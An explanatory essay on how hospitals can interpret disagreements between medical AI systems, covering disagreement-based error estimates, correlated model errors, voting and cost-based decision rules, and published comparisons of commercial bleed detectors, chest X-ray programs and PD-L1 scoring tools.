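Perhaps a hospital doesn't need to know whether its cases are unfamiliar if it knows how often the systems are wrong about them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same pictures with different random seeds and counted how often the two gave different labels. The error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so anyone could estimate the error rate from unlabelled pictures.

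They also proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is well calibrated. To see why, take the scans that 90% of the networks label as a bleed. If the ensemble is well calibrated, 90% of those scans show one. A network picked at random is wrong if it reports a bleed that isn't there (0.9 × 0.1) or misses one that is (0.1 × 0.9), which adds up to 18% of the time. Two networks picked at random disagree if one reports a bleed and the other doesn't, which also happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The same reasoning works for any other split among the networks.

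Now suppose only 60% of those scans show a bleed. The networks still disagree 18% of the time, but the error rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new cases requires the true answers, and anyone who has those can simply count the errors. They also trained 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and was markedly worse on pictures from a different source. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement could help identify the harder cases, but it couldn't be relied on to show how many errors to expect.

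Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks that had first trained on a large general collection of pictures, the disagreement rate roughly matched the error rate in all but three of the twelve combinations. The exceptions included training on photographs and testing on sketches, and the reverse. A clinic with a new camera cannot tell in advance whether its own case is an exception.

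Even on familiar data, errors that all the models share produce no disagreement, and Lockfisch and colleagues found some of these in medical images.

### Testing a batch of cases

Disagreement is a much better detector when developers train models to disagree. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, start with a model already in use and a small batch of new cases without known answers. They train further models to match the original on its training data while contradicting it on as many of the new cases as possible. Getting one more training case right counts for more than contradicting the original on the entire new batch.

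The new models can easily contradict the original on cases unlike the training data, but on cases that resemble it, they can't do so without also getting familiar cases wrong. The test therefore compares the disagreement rate on the new batch with the rates on many batches of familiar cases, and raises an alarm if it is higher than 95% of them.

The team tried this on lymph node slides from different hospitals and on heart disease records from several countries. In both datasets, changing the source made the original model noticeably less accurate. The table shows how often each method detected the change at a 5% false alarm rate.

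| Data | Batch size | Ordinary ensemble, counting disagreements | Models trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node slides | 10 | 10% | 97% |
| Lymph node slides | 50 | 13% | 96% |
| Heart disease records | 10 | 2% | 24% |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 32% | 82% |

Two finished products are much like the ordinary ensemble, because a hospital can't retrain either one to disagree with the other. When the team counted opposite verdicts on the slides, the ordinary ensemble was barely better at detecting the change than an alarm that went off at random 5% of the time. Using the models' probabilities instead raised detection to 82% of batches of 50 slides. Hospitals therefore have good reason to ask vendors for scores as well as flags.

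Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a version that needs no training data once the model is in use. They give the last layer of a network a range of possible weights, so each random draw produces a slightly different model. Before the model goes into use, they record how often these variants disagree with it on batches of familiar cases. Afterwards, they raise an alarm when the disagreement rate on a new batch exceeds nearly all of the recorded rates.

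Tests of the method on hospital records used models that predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 stayed accurate in later years, and the method rarely raised an alarm. Another model, trained only on adults aged 18 to 52, became much less accurate as patients of other ages were added, and the method detected this change. So the method can ignore some harmless changes while catching a harmful one. Its results on small batches were erratic. With ten heart disease records at a time, it detected the change 38% of the time on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 19 percentage points.

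A hospital can use these tests to detect that a batch of cases has changed, but they don't show whether a particular patient in the batch lies outside the validated range.

### Disagreement about individual patients

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models with different designs to detect bleeding in the brain and compared the models' results with those of an FDA-cleared detector on each of 2,919 head scans. The comparison requires no access to the cleared product's inner workings.

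| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The detector was wrong on 20% of all the scans, and a disagreement signaled a higher risk of error. But the detector was still right about most of the disputed scans, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of its 592 errors (23%).

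Most of the disputed scans showed subtle bleeds or things that look like blood, such as calcium deposits and tumours. The models agreed more when there was more blood. Subtle bleeds and lookalikes make a scan difficult whether or not validation covered similar scans, so the study is better evidence that disagreement indicates a hard case than that it indicates an unfamiliar one.

Warnings were also more useful when bleeding was more common. Fang and colleagues considered scans on which the detector reported no bleed and all five models contradicted it. If 30% of patients had a bleed, reviewing those scans could improve accuracy by 3.4%, with a false alarm rate of 1.1%. At 5%, the improvement fell to 0.41% and the false alarm rate rose to 1.4%.

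Disagreement has similar limits with language models. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested openly available models on several sets of medical questions, putting each question to the same model ten times and measuring how much its answers varied. When this variation was used to tell wrong answers from right ones, the area under the curve was 0.73 on the LongHealth set, but only 0.56 on a task about where emergency patients went next, where guessing would score 0.5.

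The difference depended on how consistent the wrong answers were. On LongHealth, repeated answers agreed 94% of the time when the model was right and 77% when it was wrong. On the emergency task, the figures were 83% and 79%, so variation was of very little use for spotting errors. The team concluded that checking for disagreement can't detect confident errors that a model repeats, which are the most worrying kind in medicine. A different model might expose some of them, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

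### Six explanations for a split, and how to check them

Most disagreements probably have an ordinary cause, so it makes sense to look for one before deciding that a case lies outside what validation covered. A disagreement has at least six possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same case.

Two systems may disagree because they received different inputs. One program may have analysed the thin slices of a CT scan while the other analysed the thick ones, or part of the scan may not have arrived. DNA programs can also start from different readings of the same sample. Staff can check the logs to see which file each system processed, then run both on the same file. If the systems then agree, the difference in input was probably the cause. A language model should be run several times on the same input, because its answers can change from run to run.

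Two programs can disagree about a scan because they use different thresholds, even if they rank it identically. Suppose both score a scan higher than 88% of the scans in a joint validation set. If one program flags the top 15% and the other flags the top 10%, only the first will flag this scan. To check for this, the hospital needs both programs' scores on the same past scans, since a score of 0.7 may mean different things in different products. If it has only the flags, it can still compare how often each program raises one. Programs that flag 15% and 10% of the same scans must disagree on at least 5% of them.

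Two systems may disagree because they were validated on different questions. One bleed detector may count old blood as a positive finding, while another counts only fresh blood. The hospital should compare both the vendors' written definitions of a positive finding and the instructions given to the experts who supplied the known answers. If the definitions or instructions differ, both verdicts may be correct.

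**One system is weaker on this kind of case.** Validation results for each type of case can reveal this. Suppose both programs have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on most scans, but one program's sensitivity falls to 50% on scans blurred by movement. Suppose also that 5% of patients with blurred scans have a bleed. The chance of a bleed rises to about 21% if only the stronger program flags a blurred scan, and falls to about 3% if only the weaker one does.

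This works only for types of case that staff can recognise without knowing the diagnosis. They can see that a scan is blurred, but they can't use a program's poor record on small bleeds until they know whether there is a small bleed. The validation data also has to include enough cases of the relevant type, and often it doesn't.

**The case may be ambiguous in itself**, because the data don't contain enough information for anybody to settle the question. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ensembles, distinguishes between models that are all unsure and models that are confident of different answers, even when the average prediction is the same. If both systems' scores are close to their thresholds, the case may well be ambiguous, but if one is confident of a bleed and the other is confident that there isn't one, they have probably learnt different things.

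Abe and colleagues advise caution about using ensembles to separate these kinds of uncertainty, because the two tended to rise together in their experiments. A better check is to ask several experts to read the case independently. If they also disagree, a repeat scan is likely to be more useful than a third program.

The most direct way to check whether a case is outside the validated range is to compare it with the vendor's description of its validation data, including the patients' ages, the equipment and any exclusions. A 15-year-old's scan is outside Scaida's validated range even if every program agrees about it. If the published summary leaves out the relevant detail, the hospital will have to ask the vendor.

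Software can also measure how far a new case is from the training data, but this is unreliable too. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a common distance measure to pick out pictures of dogs. The measure had an area under the curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had not required it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. Even a case clearly out of range may get a correct verdict, as VeriScout's results on postoperative scans suggest.

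A hospital can check whether a case is out of range without waiting for the systems to disagree, and it should check every case, preferably before it runs either system. In the illustration above, the systems agreed on 140 of the 200 out-of-range cases, so a hospital that checked only after a disagreement would miss those 140.

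## Can a vote or a fixed rule settle the disagreement?

A hospital could decide in advance how it will settle every split. It has five main options:

- take a majority vote among three or more systems
- take a vote but give the more accurate systems more weight
- follow whichever system did better in validation
- act if any system raises an alarm
- act only if all of them do

Two systems that disagree are tied, so a majority vote needs at least one more. Weighting breaks the tie, but with only two systems the heavier one always wins, which amounts to following it. A hospital with two systems is therefore choosing between the last three rules. For the 10,000 patients in the earlier illustration, 500 of whom had the disease, two 90% systems with unrelated errors would give these results:

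| Rule | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either system raises an alarm | 5 | 1,805 |
| Follow one system | 50 | 950 |
| Act only if both raise an alarm | 95 | 95 |

These rules reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. A majority vote seems better because it can reduce both. If the hospital added a third, equally accurate system whose errors were also unrelated to the others', a vote would miss only 14 cases and raise 266 false alarms.

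### Condorcet's theorem

The case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

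If each of three voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 90%, this comes to 97.2%, and with five voters it rises to 99.1%.

Voters who never communicate can still fail to be independent, because the same thing may influence all of them. The encyclopedia's examples include shared evidence, shared methods, and distractions such as noise or heat. AI systems that read the same scan always share that evidence.

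Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If 3% of scans are misleading even to an ideal reader, a vote among a thousand systems reading the same scan will still be wrong about 3% of the time.

Among equally misleading scans, the systems' remaining errors might well be independent, as the theorem requires. But each system may be wrong more often than right on those scans, and then voting makes errors more likely. If each of three systems has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has only a 35% chance. Theorems with weaker assumptions can still show that larger groups are more reliable, but not that very large groups are infallible.

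### How many votes is a panel worth?

The loss of independence can be measured with a formula from survey sampling. Mark each system 1 for every case it gets wrong and 0 for every case it gets right, and let φ be the average correlation between pairs of systems. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With k systems, the variance of the average mark is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if the errors were unrelated. The panel therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent votes:

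effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/φ, so a panel with an average correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than two votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The nine votes were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

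The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation, nine independent models with the same error patterns reached about 94%. Some pairs are harder than others for everyone, but that explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the pairs into more levels of difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a pair, so these estimates leave out difficulty that affects only language models.

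All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong instead of 9.1%. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when the models disagreed.

Weighting the models by accuracy raised the panel's score to only 72.2%. On the four datasets Kohli tested, accuracy weighting and another established method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. On three of the four, the best single model beat the panel, once by 6.5 percentage points. Weighting helps little when the models are about equally accurate, because a mistake that most of them make will still win the vote.

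Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and a panel of the best model from each family was worth 1.9 votes.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers, because the human majority is a doubtful standard for pairs on which people disagreed. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

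### Shared errors in other systems

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. They hoped to make critical programs safer by having people write several versions separately and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted.

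In a million further tests, six versions never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were unrelated.

Some students had independently made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. The programs had no training data in common, so the shared failures must have come partly from the difficulty of the problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with the method again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

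Language models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where questions had more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

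Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared models from different developers and corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

More recent models fit this pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual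 models.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't share a weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. However, it measured error as the difference between the forecast and what happened, which includes luck. Two forecasters who both correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss.

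In practice, voting has produced small gains. The best three-model panel in *SLMJury* (2026) scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single model. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), voting among three models added about one percentage point, but would have added about nine if the models' errors had been independent.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single system. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

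Shared errors only partly explain this result, because the panel also included weak models, the worst of which scored 0.577. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, so the vote did much better than a model picked at random. Kohli's panel also beat its average member, by more than four points. A vote is therefore reasonable for someone who has several systems and doesn't know which is best. If good validation data from the same kind of case shows which system is best, following that system will often be as accurate as a vote and cheaper.

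"Better validated" should mean more accurate on such cases, though. A larger validation study measures a system's accuracy more precisely, but that accuracy may still be lower than its competitor's.

### Why average correlation is not enough for three systems

Panels with the same accuracy and the same average correlation between their errors can have very different error rates when they vote. Suppose three systems are each wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and each pair shares four of those errors. The average correlation is 0.33, and the panel is equivalent to 1.8 independent votes, whether or not the pairs share the same four errors. If all three systems are wrong on the same four cases, a majority vote is wrong on only those four. If each pair is wrong together on a different four, the vote is wrong on 12 cases, which is worse than using any one of the systems.

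Hossain and colleagues similarly found that no fixed rule they tested for combining votes was best both when most of a panel shared the same errors and when errors were concentrated in a smaller group. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the rule. When they did this for eight other datasets, the selected rule was a plain majority vote every time. A majority vote is therefore a sensible default for a panel of three or more, but it should still be checked against known answers.

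A hospital should also count the cases on which every system is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models had predicted about 2%. If all the systems are wrong on the same 5.2% of cases, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 94.8%.

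Even that limit may be unattainable. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but voting could not identify which one. Chen tried four methods of predicting which of 15 models would be right about a question. The most successful method achieved only 9% of the possible improvement over the best single model, and that gain may have been due to chance.

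### Errors that no split reveals

With two systems, the correlation and the error rates are enough to work out how often both are wrong. If each is wrong on a share p of cases, then:

chance that both are wrong = p² + φp(1 − p)

For two systems that are each right 90% of the time, p is 0.1, and the chance that both are wrong is 1% if their errors are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, that chance rises to 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%. Both systems would then miss about 23 of the 500 patients with the disease, rather than 5. The table shows the effect on all 10,000 patients, assuming the same correlation among those with and without the disease.

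| Verdicts | Patients, unrelated errors | Chance of disease | Patients, correlation 0.39 | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 500 | 81% | 851 | 50% |
| Split | 1,800 | 5% | 1,098 | 5% |
| Both negative | 7,700 | 0.06% | 8,051 | 0.28% |

The systems now disagree 39% less often, although neither has become more accurate. A split means the same as before, but agreement is less reliable, since two positive verdicts are now right only half the time. No rule for settling splits can help the 23 patients whom both systems missed, because the systems agreed on those cases.

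The figure of 0.39 comes from language models classifying sentences, so it is only an illustration here.

### How costs decide between the rules

Whether to act on a split depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let R be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and let p now be the chance that the patient has the disease, given both verdicts. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss costs R. The expected cost of acting is 1 − p, because acting is a mistake only if there is no disease. The expected cost of not acting is pR. Acting is better when pR is greater than 1 − p, which means:

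p > 1 / (1 + R)

For a split with a 5% chance of disease, acting becomes worthwhile once R passes 19. At exactly 19, all three rules in the first table do the same total harm, equivalent to 1,900 false alarms. This is the total for acting on either alarm (5 × 19 + 1,805), following one system (50 × 19 + 950), and requiring both alarms (95 × 19 + 95). The hospital should act on any alarm if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and require both alarms if it is less than 19 times as bad.

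Requiring both alarms makes sense only if acting on two alarms is worthwhile, which takes an R above 0.23 when the systems' errors are unrelated and above about 1 when the correlation is 0.39. If R is high enough, the hospital should act even when neither system raises an alarm. That threshold is about 1,540 with unrelated errors and about 360 with the correlation.

Following the more accurate system is the best rule when the gap in accuracy is large enough. In the earlier example of blurred scans, the chance of a bleed was 21% if only the stronger program flagged the scan and 3% if only the weaker one did. Acting on a flag from the stronger program alone is worthwhile once R passes 3.8, while acting on a flag from the weaker program alone requires an R of about 34. When R is between those values, the hospital should follow the stronger program.

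R also depends on the action. Having a radiologist read a scan sooner does little harm if there is no bleed, so R is high and a 5% chance of a bleed may be enough to justify it. Reversing a patient's blood thinners is riskier, so the same disagreement may not justify it.

In a criminal trial, most people would put R below 1. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, R is 0.1 and the court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 91%. Dietrich and List proved that when all the jurors rely on the same evidence, even an unlimited number of them may be unable to meet such a standard.

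### When a fixed rule is defensible

A fixed rule is defensible if the institution has measured the systems' joint accuracy on its own cases and agreed beforehand on how serious each kind of error is. It can measure joint accuracy by running both systems on past cases with known answers and counting how often the finding was real for each combination of verdicts.

Estimating this rate can take many cases. Suppose a hospital has 200 past splits and 10 of them were real. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%, so acting could become worthwhile at an R anywhere from about 10 to 40. If the hospital puts R at 20, it can't yet tell which rule is better.

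Sometimes a small number of disputed cases is enough to choose a rule. Of the 87 scans on which Aidoc and Viz.ai disagreed, 43 showed a bleed (95% confidence interval about 39% to 60%). At that rate, moving disputed scans up the queue is worthwhile if a miss is even twice as bad as a false alarm, and for urgent reading it is surely much worse than that. The medical centre in that comparison could reasonably send every disputed scan to the front of the queue, but another hospital would need to count bleeds among its own disputed scans first.

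Unless staff agree in advance how serious each kind of error would be, they can choose whichever rule supports the verdict they already prefer. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that used a rule fixed in advance. Two separately written programs controlled the signals, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. Few people would object to this rule, because an unnecessary red light delays a train, while a wrong green one could cause a collision. The rule offers no protection when both programs make the same mistake.

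A fixed rule is much harder to defend when nobody knows how the systems perform together. The clinic with the new retinal camera does not know this, and neither does a hospital whose vendor has just replaced one of its programs, because the new version may make different errors. A hospital also cannot apply the rate from its past disagreements to a patient outside the validated range.

People may also disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. An older patient on blood thinners may fear a false alarm far more than the committee that set R did, so a rule that is right for the average patient could be wrong for this one.

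Finally, the formula compares only acting with not acting. If a radiologist can read the disputed scan within ten minutes, waiting for that reading will often be better than either, and a rule that leaves out this option will lead to mistakes the hospital could easily have avoided.

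## What happens when medical AI systems disagree?

Before a hospital can choose a rule for settling disagreements between AI systems, it has to know which system tends to be right when they differ. The best evidence comes from studies that test several commercial products on the same patients. Most of these studies report each product's accuracy but not how often any two products gave different answers. Readers can still use the published totals to work out limits on how often the products disagreed and how often each was right when they did.

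### Three bleed detectors in Stockholm

Järlevi and colleagues sent 3,902 emergency head scans from late 2022 to three companies whose bleed detectors had a CE mark and FDA clearance. One company was Aidoc. The other two asked to stay anonymous, so I will call their products A and B. All three detectors ran at their default thresholds. Two radiologists had already read each scan as part of normal care, first the doctor on call, usually a trainee, and then a specialist within a few days.

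On 3,517 scans, neither the radiologists nor the programs found a bleed. A radiologist reviewed the other 385, and a neuroradiologist settled the doubtful ones. They confirmed 176 bleeds.

| | Product A | Product B | Aidoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds caught (of 176) | 108 (61.4%) | 112 (63.6%) | 159 (90.3%) |
| False alarms (3,726 patients without a bleed) | 105 | 94 | 39 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 51% | 54% | 80% |

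The doctors on call caught 86.4% of the bleeds and the specialists caught 95.5%.

A and B were worse than Aidoc at distinguishing bleeds from everything else on this hospital's scans. They caught fewer bleeds and also raised more false alarms, which different thresholds cannot explain.

The study doesn't report how often the programs agreed with each other, but we can work out the limits for A and Aidoc. Aidoc caught 51 more bleeds than A, so they disagreed on at least 51 bleeds, and at most 85 if they never missed the same one. The same reasoning gives between 66 and 144 disagreements among patients without a bleed. In total, A and Aidoc disagreed on between 117 and 229 patients, or 3% to 6%.

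We can also estimate roughly which program to trust when they disagree. When only Aidoc raised an alarm, at least 51 of the alarms were real and at most 39 were false, so at least about 57% were real. When only A raised an alarm, at most 17 were real, because Aidoc missed only 17 bleeds, and at least 66 were false, so at most about 20% were real. Disagreement between the two programs often just reflected that A was much weaker at this hospital, even though regulators had cleared both.

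### What set off the false alarms

The programs made different kinds of mistakes. Of the 110 structures that A wrongly flagged, 85 were the falx, a fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, or a nearby venous sinus. B most often flagged ordinary brain tissue (23 of 98 false alarms), and the reviewers could find no cause for another 17. Aidoc most often flagged meningiomas, which are usually benign tumours (14 of 39). These counts aren't quite consistent with the rest of the study, which excluded patients with meningiomas from its accuracy figures.

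The programs mark the suspicious area, so a radiologist can see when an alarm raised only by A is over the falx and has a reason to doubt it. Real bleeds can also occur there, so the radiologist still needs to check it.

Some false alarms did overlap. The three programs raised 238 false alarms on at most 209 patients, so at least 29 were on a patient whom another program had also wrongly flagged. If the programs' errors had been unrelated, we would expect only about five such overlaps.

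### What the radiologists missed

Eight bleeds were missed by both radiologists but caught by at least one program. Aidoc caught six of them, B three and A two. This is a good argument for using AI alongside radiologists, but there may have been other missed bleeds, because nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans on which all five readings were negative. Any bleed on those scans counted as a correct negative, so the true sensitivities of the programs and the radiologists may be somewhat lower than reported.

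Järlevi and colleagues suggest that AI and radiologists often make different mistakes and can therefore catch each other's, but their own figures give this only limited support. All three programs had more trouble with the bleeds that the doctor on call had missed, most of which were very small and shallow. Aidoc caught 93% of the bleeds the doctor had found and 71% of those the doctor had missed. Program B caught 72% and 13%, and program A caught 69% and 13%, although other totals in the study imply that A caught 25% of the missed bleeds.

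The study also estimated that the doctor on call and Aidoc together would catch 96.0% of bleeds without any extra false alarms. This estimate assumes the doctor accepts every correct alarm and rejects every false one. Real doctors will do worse, especially when they are tired or have already seen many false alarms. The study covers only one hospital, with scanners from one manufacturer, so A and B might do better elsewhere.

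### When neither bleed detector is simply better

By contrast, Aidoc and Viz.ai were right on a similar number of their disagreements, even though Aidoc was much more sensitive. Aidoc missed only about one bleed, so it must have been right on nearly all of the 43 disagreements that turned out to be bleeds. Viz.ai raised very few false alarms, so it was right on most of the other 44.

The figures in the summary are not fully consistent. Each of those 44 splits requires a false alarm, but the published specificities allow for only about 38 across the two programs. Aidoc failed to process ten scans that Viz.ai analysed, and the researchers may have counted some of those as splits.

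Aidoc's *How High-Performance Clinical AI Helps Institutions Meet AHA/ASA Guidelines* describes a larger study of more than 4,000 scans at one academic institution. Aidoc's product caught 94.4% of bleeds and missed 20, while an unnamed competitor caught 59.5% and missed 145, so the two must have disagreed on at least 125 bleeds. The competitor again had the higher specificity, 99.0% against 97.4%. The study Aidoc describes favors its own product, but that product also did best in Stockholm, where the hospital ran the comparison.

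In Seoul, the products differed mainly in their false alarms. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* found no significant difference in sensitivity among the four, but the share of alarms that were real ranged from 57% to 98%. Two of the products, JLK-ICH and HyperInsight-ICH, each missed about five of the 52 bleeds. Among the 384 patients without a bleed, JLK-ICH raised about 35 false alarms and HyperInsight-ICH about one. When JLK-ICH raised an alarm and HyperInsight-ICH did not, the chance of a bleed was therefore at most about 13%.

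A hospital that compared only the sensitivities of those two products would have expected them to be interchangeable. It would have been surprised by how often they disagreed and had no reason to trust one over the other.

### Chest X-rays: the better program depends on the finding

A chest X-ray program that is better at detecting one abnormality may be worse at detecting another. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two CE-marked programs on 1,707 X-rays at a hospital in Ankara. Every patient had also had a CT scan, which shows far more detail, so the radiologists could use it to check which abnormalities were present.

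| Abnormality | Vendor A caught | Vendor B caught | Vendor A false alarms | Vendor B false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 97 of 127 | 36 of 127 | 18 | 7 |
| Lung nodule | 139 of 195 | 98 of 195 | 146 | 92 |
| Fluid around the lung | 407 of 482 | 296 of 482 | 195 | 85 |
| Collapsed lung | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 | 383 |

For fractures, vendor A's program was clearly more useful. When it alone reported a fracture, it was right at least 77% of the time.

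For collapsed lungs, vendor B's program caught more cases than vendor A's but raised 383 false alarms. We can work out how many cases each program alone caught from the study's significance test, which uses only the cases on which the two programs differed. The test gives the reported p-value of 0.063 when there are five such cases and all go the same way (2 × 0.5⁵), so vendor B's program must have caught all 12 of the collapsed lungs that vendor A's caught, plus five more. But vendor A's program did not raise at least 363 of vendor B's false alarms, so when vendor B's program alone reported a collapsed lung, it was right less than 2% of the time. Twenty collapsed lungs are too few to give a precise sensitivity for either program, but the false alarm rates rest on 1,715 negative assessments.

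Vendor A's and vendor B's programs were almost equally accurate overall at assessing fluid around the lung. They disagreed on at least 221 of 1,804 assessments, and vendor A's was right on one more of these than vendor B's. But vendor B's program was more accurate on standard X-rays, by 89.6% to 86.8%, while vendor A's was more accurate, by 78.0% to 66.8%, on X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to move.

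Staff know which machine took an X-ray before they know the diagnosis, so a hospital could follow a different program for each kind of machine. It should first check the pattern on its own patients. The Ankara study included only people who also needed a CT scan, and it left out abnormalities that the radiologists judged invisible on the X-ray. They judged this after seeing the CT scan, which can make a faint abnormality on the X-ray seem more obvious than it was.

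Differences between products can be even larger for cancer. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a comparison of seven manufacturers' programs for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays, with 5,235 patients. The least sensitive program detected 20.8% of the cancers and the most sensitive detected 77.8%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 57% of them. Sensitivity alone doesn't show which program a doctor should trust, because the most sensitive one may also raise the most false alarms.

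### A lung cancer score that affects treatment

Some disagreements are about treatment rather than whether a patient is ill. Many lung tumours carry a protein called PD-L1, which helps them evade the immune system. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors can counteract this, and they tend to work better when more of the tumour's cells carry the protein. Pathologists therefore stain a sample of the tumour and estimate the percentage of its cells that carry PD-L1.

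The important cut-offs are 1% and 50%. Depending on the drug and the country, a score above one of them can make a patient eligible for a checkpoint inhibitor, sometimes without chemotherapy. A patient could miss out on a drug that would have helped if the score is too low, or get one that is less likely to work if it is too high.

Six pathologists and two commercial programs scored the same 51 lung cancers in *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* (Plass, Olteanu and colleagues, 2025). One program, Roche's uPath, had European certification for deciding whether a score is at least 50%. Visiopharm sold the other for research use only.

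They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers agree on 80% of tumours and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

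Kappa among the six pathologists was 0.662 when the tumours were sorted into three groups (below 1%, from 1% to below 50%, and 50% or more). It was 0.551 between the pathologists' median score and Visiopharm's program, and 0.160 between the median score and uPath. The 95% confidence interval for uPath ran from −0.052 to 0.371, so its agreement with the pathologists may have been no better than chance. The study gives no kappa between the two programs.

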